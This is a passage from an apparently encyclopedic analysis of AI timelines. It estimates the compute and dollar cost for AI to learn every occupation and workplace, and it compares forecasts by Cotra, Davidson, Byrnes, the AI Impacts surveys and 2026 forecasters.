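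Even after this adjustment, Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only about 5%. If it were right, a company could probably have trained a transformative model for between $30 million and $1 billion, and several companies that could afford this hadn't done it. She put 65% of the weight on anchors that scaled up existing neural networks, with medians between about 10³¹ and 10³⁸ FLOP. These medians differed mostly because of how long each anchor assumed a model must act before it learns whether it did well. She gave the most weight, 30%, to the anchor that assumed hours or days. She gave another 10% to an anchor based on all the computing that animal brains had done during evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

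In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), Steven Byrnes defends the low figure by assuming that human intelligence relies on a learning algorithm quite unlike deep neural networks and that researchers will eventually work it out, though he says he doesn't exactly believe this. The amount of data existing models need would then be irrelevant, since a machine using the brain's algorithm should learn from about as much experience as a person. Companies' failure to build such a machine would also prove little, because they can't buy an algorithm that hasn't been discovered.

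Byrnes also thought the machine might need less computing than the brain. The figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second is for simulating the brain's cells, which is wasteful. If 30 neurons pass a signal in a loop to produce a rhythm, a programmer can replace them with one line of code for a sine wave. He thought there was a more than 25% chance that training would cost under $10 million once engineers had refined the method.

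His reply answers Cotra's argument about companies well, but it makes the cost depend on a discovery, and searching for that discovery could cost far more than the final training run. Checking Cotra's figures against 2026 models can't settle the disagreement, because she was estimating what training would take with 2020 algorithms.

### From one lifetime to every job

The following example is this reference's own, not Cotra's or Byrnes's. It keeps the rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and assumes that a machine learns exactly as efficiently as a person. The machine spends 18 years acquiring its base and two years learning each of 1,000 occupations. Its copies then spend two months learning the local knowledge in each of 3.5 billion jobs.

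The price of computing converts these times into dollars. Customers were paying $2.74 an hour in mid-October to rent an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and the example assumes that it averages 40% of that. At $2.74 an hour, one dollar then buys about 5.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

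| What the machine learns | Time | FLOP | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base | 18 years, once | 5.7 × 10²³ | $1.1 million |
| Occupations | 2 years for each of 1,000 | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | $120 million |
| Local knowledge | 2 months in each of 3.5 billion jobs | 1.8 × 10³¹ | $35 trillion |
| For comparison, everything that everyone has learned | 8 billion lifetimes of 10⁹ seconds | 8 × 10³³ | $15 quadrillion |

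The base and all the occupations together take about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Compared with that total, local learning takes nearly 300,000 times as much compute, and reliving everyone's life would take 125 million times as much. Reliving everyone's life would also cost 15 times what Mahoney expected to pay for asking people what they know.

These times include nights and weekends, as Cotra's do. If copies learned only 40 hours a week, two months would cost about $2,400 per job instead of $10,000, and the total for local learning would be about $8 trillion.

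O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, lists 1,016 occupations and has detailed data on 923. It also sorts occupations by how much preparation they need, as O*NET's *Job Zones* explains.

| Job zone | Usual preparation | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | A few days to a year of training on the job | Security guards, dishwashers |
| 3 | Vocational school, an associate's degree or experience, with a year or two of training | Electricians, medical assistants |
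| 4 | A four-year degree in most cases, and several years of experience or training | Graphic designers, sales managers |
| 5 | Graduate school in most cases, and often more than five years of experience | Pharmacists, lawyers |

Two years is therefore about right for the third zone and too short for the fourth and fifth. The average may also be rising. Rivkin and Gregory (2025) explain in *O*NET Job Zones in Transition* that O*NET merged its two lowest zones because automation and higher skill requirements had left few occupations in the lowest one.

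Longer training hardly changes the total. Surgeons train for up to 11 years after school, and if all 1,000 occupations took that long, the cost of teaching them would rise to about $670 million. O*NET also lists 56,495 job titles. If each were a separate occupation that took 11 years to learn, the cost would be $38 billion, about a thousandth of the cost of local learning.

The two-month estimate is the weakest figure in the example because O*NET doesn't separate what a new employee learns about the trade from what they learn about the workplace. Local learning would cost $4 trillion if it took one week and $210 trillion if it took a year.

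### How current training runs compare

Laboratories usually keep their use of computing secret, but in December Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken under 10²⁶ operations to train, including some of the most capable models anywhere (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN 2026), Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there pointed out that the largest models may still have used more. Other laboratories may also use more, since Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors (IT之家 2026, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*).

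At October's rental price, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $190 million. That much computing is more than the worked example needs for the base and all 1,000 occupations. If a machine could learn as efficiently as a person, a single training run of a size laboratories already pay for could teach it every occupation in the O*NET database. Today's models have learned less from the same amount of computing, since they still fail at much of the work in many of these occupations.

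The same figure shows that learning from little data is different from learning with little computing. A model trained on ten trillion tokens takes in about 40,000 lifetimes of language, but 10²⁶ FLOP is only 100 lifetimes of a brain's activity. The model does far less computing for each word than a brain does in the time it takes to hear one. A developer can therefore afford to train a base model that needs an enormous amount of text, if that text exists.

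The final training run is also only part of the cost of a base. OpenAI is projected to spend $19 billion on research computing in 2026, enough for 100 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, and most of that money presumably goes to experiments and models that are never released. Even if *B* is $19 billion, or ten times that, it is still small compared with $35 trillion.

### What it costs to run the machines

At 40% of full speed, matching the assumed speed of a brain takes two and a half H100s, which together cost about $7 an hour. If a machine works 2,000 hours a year in each of 3.5 billion jobs, the running costs would be $48 trillion a year. So *R* would exceed the total cost of local learning within the first year. It would also be close to the world's total wages, which Besiroglu put at about $60 trillion.

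Published figures for real systems are both above and below $7 an hour. Latent.Space put the cost of using GPT-6 Astra as an engineer at under $6 an hour, while *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, a forum post, reports that Anthropic spent about $22 an hour on each automated researcher in an experiment.

Running costs depend partly on where a model stores its knowledge. A model does roughly two FLOP per parameter for each token, and the same post cites an estimate that people think at about 13 tokens a second. At that speed, the computing for a model that used a trillion parameters for every token would cost about 18 cents an hour, and for Karpathy's billion-parameter core it would cost a fiftieth of a cent. Real systems cost more, partly because they produce many more tokens than a person would and partly because providers charge a margin. A model that stored the full stock of human knowledge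 in 4 × 10¹⁶ parameters and used all of them for every token would cost $7,000 an hour. Even a system that needed the full stock would therefore have to leave most of it unused when producing each token.

Nobody could buy this much computing at October's price. Filling every job would take about two billion H100s running day and night, and an order of that size would push the price up until manufacturers had built many more factories. Even in the short run, the price is hard to predict. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. By late November, sellers had unsold servers and rental prices were falling, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*.

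### Which assumptions move the total most

Leaving running costs aside, changing one assumption at a time gives these totals for all the learning:

| Change to the worked example | Total cost of learning |
|---|---|
| None | $35 trillion |
| Every occupation takes 11 years | $35 trillion |
| Copies in the same workplace share everything they learn | $1 trillion |
| Copies share nothing, so each learns the base and its occupation separately | $4.3 quadrillion |
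| The machine needs 1,000 times as much computing as a person to learn anything | $35 quadrillion |
| Computing for a given result becomes 1,000 times cheaper | $35 billion |
| Each machine also takes up ten hours of a colleague's time, at $100 an hour | $39 trillion |

Inefficient learning raises the total more than anything else in the table, and nearly all of the increase comes from local learning. A factor of 1,000, Cotra's median adjustment, would raise the base to $1.1 billion and the occupations to $120 billion. The AI industry already spends more than that on data centres each year. But local learning would cost $10 million per job, which hardly any employer would pay.

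Money may not be the main obstacle. If the machine needed 1,000 times as much experience as a person, two months in a new job would become 167 years, and no pharmacy has that many years of records. A developer can make up for inefficient learning in an occupation by hiring more experts and running more simulations, but each workplace produces only a limited amount of data about itself. The third position therefore depends heavily on models learning local facts efficiently in their context windows, even if they still learn slowly when their parameters are updated. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games suggest that this is possible for rules a model can discover in a single session.

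Pooling has the next largest effect. If copies shared nothing, the second position would cost more than Mahoney's plan. Most of the saving comes from copying base and occupational knowledge, which developers already know how to do. Sharing local knowledge within each workplace saves a further $34 trillion, assuming 100 million workplaces with 35 jobs each. This estimate is probably too high, since a pharmacist and a porter in the same hospital need to know different things about it.

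Even if AI learns very inefficiently, falling prices could make up for it. CNAS, a Washington think tank, projected some years ago that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years. Cheaper chips can account for only a small part of that fall. By Cotra's estimate, 10²⁴ FLOP cost about $10 million in 2019, and the same amount costs about $1.9 million at October's rental price, a fivefold fall in seven years. Better algorithms have reduced the cost much more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. But that estimate comes from benchmark scores, and nobody knows whether the cost of learning a particular workplace is falling nearly that fast.

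Cheaper computing doesn't make people's time cheaper, so the price of experts matters more as other costs fall. In the worked example, colleagues' time adds only a tenth to the total. If computing became 1,000 times cheaper, the same ten hours per job would cost 100 times as much as all the computing. For training skill by skill, doubling what experts charge to write tasks would add about $30 billion to the $130 billion cost. Pay rates affect Mahoney's plan the most, since nearly all its cost is wages. At $100 an hour instead of $7, his interviews would cost about $15 quadrillion.

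### Why local learning is a recurring cost

A copy that has learned a job has to keep up with changes in the workplace. If a share *d* of local knowledge goes out of date each year, the cost of local learning over *T* years is

*J* × *L* × (1 + *d* × *T*)

If half of this knowledge goes out of date each year, keeping it current costs $18 trillion a year, and the total cost after ten years is about $210 trillion. Occupational knowledge also goes out of date, but one update works for every copy of the AI. Replacing a tenth of it each year would cost about $12 million for all 1,000 occupations.

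Unlike workers, machines don't resign and take what they know with them, but an employer may want to replace its model every few months as better ones come out. Written notes will work with the new model, but changes to the old model's parameters usually won't, so the new one would have to be trained on the old records again. This gives employers that upgrade often a reason to keep local knowledge in notes, even if a model learns more thoroughly through its parameters.

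Upkeep could decide whether a machine is cheaper than a person. In the worked example, one machine costs about $14,000 a year to run and $5,000 a year to keep up to date. If the world's workers earn a total of $60 trillion a year, the average is about $17,000, so the machine would cost slightly more than the average worker even after its employer had paid for its first two months. It would still cost much less than a pharmacist earning $100,000. Without upkeep, it would cost about $3,000 a year less than the average worker, and those savings would take more than three years to cover the cost of its initial local learning.

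## How the answer changes the estimated timing

A machine that could learn any job as well as a person would not yet have learned any when its developer finished it. The interval between general competence and economy-wide automation depends on what AI would still need to know and how quickly it could acquire that knowledge. The assumptions behind the cost estimates also give rough lengths for this interval, leaving aside robots, regulation and chip shortages.

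| Position | What AI still needs | Assumed pace | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full stock of knowledge must be collected | 18,500 hours of explanation from each person | Everyone talks for an hour a day | 51 years |
| A human-level base and the ability to learn are enough | Two years for each occupation, then two months in each workplace | Copies learn at human speed, all at once | Just over 2 years |
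| Written knowledge and training skill by skill are enough | 100,000 skills, with 300 exercises for each | 15,000 experts work full-time, at ten hours an exercise | 10 years |

All three intervals could change a lot. If only 1% of what each person knows is unique to them, Mahoney's interviews would take about six months at an hour a day. Ten times as many experts could write all the exercises in a year. The copies learning surgery might need 11 years instead of two, because they can read faster than a person but can't make patients recover faster.

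A shortage of chips might also delay full automation, even if AI learns very well. Filling every job would take about two billion H100s by the earlier estimate. If the world had the equivalent of 50 million and that number doubled every year, reaching two billion would take more than five years.

### Davidson's effective FLOP gap

The best-known model of this interval leaves out most of these details and is based on computing. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. The report weights tasks by their economic value in 2020 and includes the mental part of manual jobs, such as a plumber's judgement about a leak. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably adapt their software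 and working methods within a year if they made it a priority.

The model assumes that AI becomes more capable as effective compute increases, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run

The effective FLOP gap is the effective FLOP needed for all cognitive tasks divided by the effective FLOP needed for 20% of them. Davidson's best guess, based on several kinds of evidence, was 10,000, but he thought anything from about 10 to 100,000,000 was plausible.

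| Evidence | Reasoning | Gap it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier language models | GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and two more improvements of that size might be enough | About 100,000 |
| Brain size | A brain ten times larger might add 120 IQ points, and a model ten times larger takes about 100 times as much compute to train | About 100 |
| Length of tasks | The hardest work may require training on tasks that last a month instead of ten seconds | More than 100,000 |
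| Difficulty of automating part of a job | The tasks in a job are so entangled that AI able to take over some of them may be nearly able to take over all | Smaller than it would otherwise be |

None of this is strong evidence. The brain-size figure, for example, comes from extrapolating a small statistical difference between people far beyond any brain that has ever existed, an extrapolation Davidson himself called heroic.

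Davidson's first, simple estimate of the time needed to cross the gap ignored any help from AI. Developers could gain one factor of ten fairly quickly by using more of the world's chips for a single training run. Better chips, better algorithms and larger budgets would have to supply the other three, at about 0.4 factors of ten a year, so crossing the whole gap would take about eight years. A fuller simulation added bottlenecks, which raised the estimate to 12 years, and then AI's contribution to research, which cut it to five.

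That contribution depends on the share of research tasks that AI can do, *x*. If people concentrate on the remaining tasks, research speeds up by a factor of at least 1 ÷ (1 − *x*). Running many more copies of the AI can raise this to as much as 1 ÷ (1 − *x*)³, under Davidson's assumption about how much the remaining tasks slow research overall. AI that did half the tasks would make research two to eight times as fast.

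Davidson then ran the simulation 10,000 times with different assumptions. The median interval was about three years, partly because the typical run had a smaller gap than his best guess. The interval was less than ten months in a tenth of the runs and more than 12 years in another tenth.

### Where knowledge enters the model

Davidson's model has no separate input for data or training environments, which he listed as a limitation. He suggested that a fuller version could include a "FLOP-data gap", which developers would cross with more computing, better data or both. But he noted that the supply of high-quality data wasn't already doubling every one to three years.

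Knowledge affects the size of the gap. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a companion post, Davidson explains that AI has an advantage at tasks with plenty of training data and at tasks where memorising a lot helps. If such tasks make up most of the first 20%, the rest could be far harder.

The word "readily" also implies that AI can acquire local knowledge quickly. If a hospital can adapt AI to its pharmacy within a year, the AI must be able to learn what is specific to that pharmacy in that time. A machine that learns a workplace in two months could easily do this, but not one that needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person or has to wait for someone to interview the staff of every hospital. The three-year estimate is therefore much more consistent with the view that a human-level base and the ability to learn are enough than with Mahoney's view.

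Davidson lengthened most of his personal estimates by about 30% to allow for obstacles that the model omits, including gathering data. He also distinguished AI's ability to do tasks from its actual use. He expected about ten years to pass between AI actually doing 20% of economic tasks and doing more than 95%, because new technologies spread slowly, workers would resist, and people would hesitate to hand over important decisions.

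### A flaw in the curve and a re-run

A critic who went through the model's code found that making the last jobs harder to automate makes the first ones easier. The code works out the compute for every level of automation from the amount needed for all tasks, *C*, and the gap, *G*:

- 20% of tasks need *C* ÷ *G*.
- 5% of tasks need *C* ÷ *G*^1.36.

Suppose someone decides that surgery and similar work needs 1,000 times as much compute as Davidson thought, but keeps the same estimate for the easiest 20% of tasks. *C* rises from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ and *G* from 10⁴ to 10⁷, so 20% still needs 10³². But the amount for 5% falls by a factor of about 12, even though believing surgery is harder to automate is no reason to think the easiest tasks need less compute. In the model, investors then notice AI's potential about two and a half years sooner, which speeds up everything that follows.

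The critic also doubted Davidson's conclusion that the interval would exceed ten years only if full automation took an enormous amount of compute. Even if the compute requirement were modest, the interval could be long because a shortage of good data delayed the later tasks or investors lost interest. The model doesn't account for the supply of data, so it can't be used to show that such a delay is unlikely. This objection matters more here than the flaw in the curve because, if Mahoney is right, data about particular trades and workplaces will be scarce.

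Davidson's best-guess settings put full automation in about 2040. Another forecaster re-ran the model in 2025 with newer figures, including Epoch AI's measurement that effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year, rather than the original 2.5-fold. This change alone moved the date to late 2034. At 12-fold growth, developers cross a 10,000-fold gap in under four years, compared with ten years at 2.5-fold.

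The other change was more speculative. The forecaster guessed that the models of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, which implied that full automation needed only 2 × 10³² FLOP of effective compute instead of 10³⁶. With both changes, the model's estimate was late 2028. The average across several scenarios, some of which assumed that growth would slow, was about 2030.

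The re-run estimated progress from AI research and applied it to the whole economy. But progress in programming is probably weak evidence of how soon AI could do a job that depends on what four people in one hospital know. In the fastest scenario, AI would be able to do every task by the end of 2026. The tests of freelance and office work already rule that out, though the central estimate could still prove right.

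### The researchers who gave two dates

AI researchers have given very different dates for two thresholds that sound almost the same. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them for AI Impacts in October 2023 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Some estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others, chosen at random, estimated when the same would be true of every occupation. The table shows the years by which the combined forecasts gave each threshold a 50% chance of being reached, in this and earlier editions of the survey.

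| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

A machine that can do every task should be able to do the tasks that make up any occupation, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the dates are far apart. The gap is therefore weak evidence of how long it would take to turn general ability into knowledge of every job.

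Adoption shouldn't explain the gap between the two dates, because respondents to both questions were told to consider only whether automation was feasible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasts, mistakenly describes the later date as requiring economic deployment. Some respondents may have made the same mistake, since the survey called the later threshold "full automation of labor", which sounds as if workers have already been replaced.

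Wording affected the answers. The result was 17 years away when researchers named the year by which tasks would have a 50% chance of being automatable, but 34 years away when they gave probabilities for fixed years. That difference is about a quarter of the 69-year gap between the two thresholds, but the survey used both wordings for both thresholds, so wording probably doesn't explain the gap.

The preceding questions may have mattered more. Before estimating when all occupations would be automated, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last. Respondents in the other group had often considered narrower tasks first, such as folding laundry. Some people may also think a job includes responsibilities that nobody would list as tasks, such as knowing when an offer needs the sales manager's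 approval. If so, part of the difference does concern the kinds of knowledge that are hardest to collect, but we can't tell from the survey how much.

The year 2116 itself deserves little weight. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years usually did so for no more than 50 years ahead, and the team extended a fitted curve beyond that. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey reports that about 15% of the researchers invited took part, and it advises treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

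A newer edition, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, is from 2024. Its full title describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The researchers answered before any of the models of 2025 and 2026 existed.

### Automating AI research first

Transformative AI may arrive sooner if it doesn't have to learn most jobs first. The blog Astral Codex Ten reports that in 2022 Cotra moved her median date for it from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because of Davidson's work. She had originally pictured a system that could do a wide range of professional work, but came to think that one able to take over AI research might be enough, because it could then develop whatever else was missing.

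This greatly reduces the knowledge needed at the start. Davidson assumed that about 20,000 good researchers worked on AI software. With Mahoney's method, paying each of them $100 an hour for 18,500 hours of interviews would cost $37 billion instead of $1 quadrillion. AI companies already have much of this knowledge in their own code, messages and records of experiments.

Astral Codex Ten repeats Davidson's example of how fast such research might go. If 20,000 people take two years to double the efficiency of AI software, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. If later doublings are 100 times harder, the next one takes four million. A company with enough chips to train a human-level AI might be able to run 100 million copies of it, which could finish in about two weeks if they never waited or duplicated one another's work. Davidson allowed about a month. But researchers also need chips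 for experiments, and a training run can take months regardless of the number of copies.

Automated researchers could produce a better learner, cheaper computing and designs for robots. They couldn't work out from first principles that a particular surgeon responds only to phone calls. Automating research first would therefore bring forward the date when a machine could learn any job, but copies of that machine would still have to spend time in each workplace to learn such details.

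Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the Mechanize co-founders, expect broad automation to come before the automation of research or at about the same time. They argue that research depends on experiments, equipment and chips as well as thinking, and that a growing economy supplies these. They also argue that an AI able to do all of a researcher's work could do many other jobs too. They have compared talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion, which would leave out the accompanying changes in finance, transport and farming. Epoch AI notes that Erdil has publicly argued that AGI is decades away.

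Erdil and Besiroglu also helped to build Epoch AI's GATE model, published in 2025, which treats automation as an economy-wide process. In the model, investors decide how much of the world's output to spend on chips, research and training. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks, which raises output, and investors can then afford more compute. Partial automation of ordinary work therefore funds the next stage, and AI does not need to take over research first. Like Davidson's model, GATE links automation to compute and has no separate stock of workplace knowledge to collect.

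The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, which fits Cotra's argument, but the agents that Owen and Bye tested were still far behind people at inventing new training methods.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Recent forecasts seem to disagree by decades, partly because they predict the dates of different events. Legg updated his forecast in late November, according to the news site Digg. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) worked out what their scenario *AI 2027* would imply if progress continued at the slower pace seen so far, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey that included superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting world events.

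| Forecast | Threshold | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | "Minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive things that people typically can | Provisionally, a 65% chance before 2028 |
| Lifland and Kokotajlo | Full automation of coding, followed by superintelligence | Late 2027 to mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing and staff |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI that outperforms a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
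| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | Median of 2047, on the same condition |

Legg's threshold is close to general competence. The expert panel's threshold requires knowledge of hundreds of occupations, but it falls short of economy-wide automation because it leaves out physical work and allows AI to cost up to five times as much as a person. The experts gave a 20% chance that AI wouldn't reach their threshold this century, and counting that possibility would move their median to the late 2050s.

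So Legg and the panel could both be right. A machine might match ordinary people at cognitive tasks in 2027 and take another two decades to outperform professionals in every office job. A gap that long would be surprising if the machine could learn as people do, since two years of training and two months in a workplace would then be enough for most occupations. It would be less surprising if the machine needed separate exercises for each occupation, or if much of the necessary knowledge had to come from people who were reluctant to share it.

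The panel's near-term forecasts soon looked too low. In April and May, its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

In October, Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, but AI experts had underestimated it too. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd himself had forecast a score of 32% by the end of the year on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and models had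 reached 94% by September. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

Forecasters outside the companies have sometimes been too optimistic as well. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted, and in July 2026 they revised that figure to about 75%.

These records are a good reason to expect earlier dates for thresholds like Legg's, which depend on abilities that benchmarks can measure. They are a weaker guide to automating the whole economy, because a model can go from 32% to 94% on mathematics problems without learning anything about a hospital's suppliers. Epoch AI checked a set of forecasts for 2025 and found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 had done about as well as those who expected it later, so accuracy over that one year doesn't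 favour either group.
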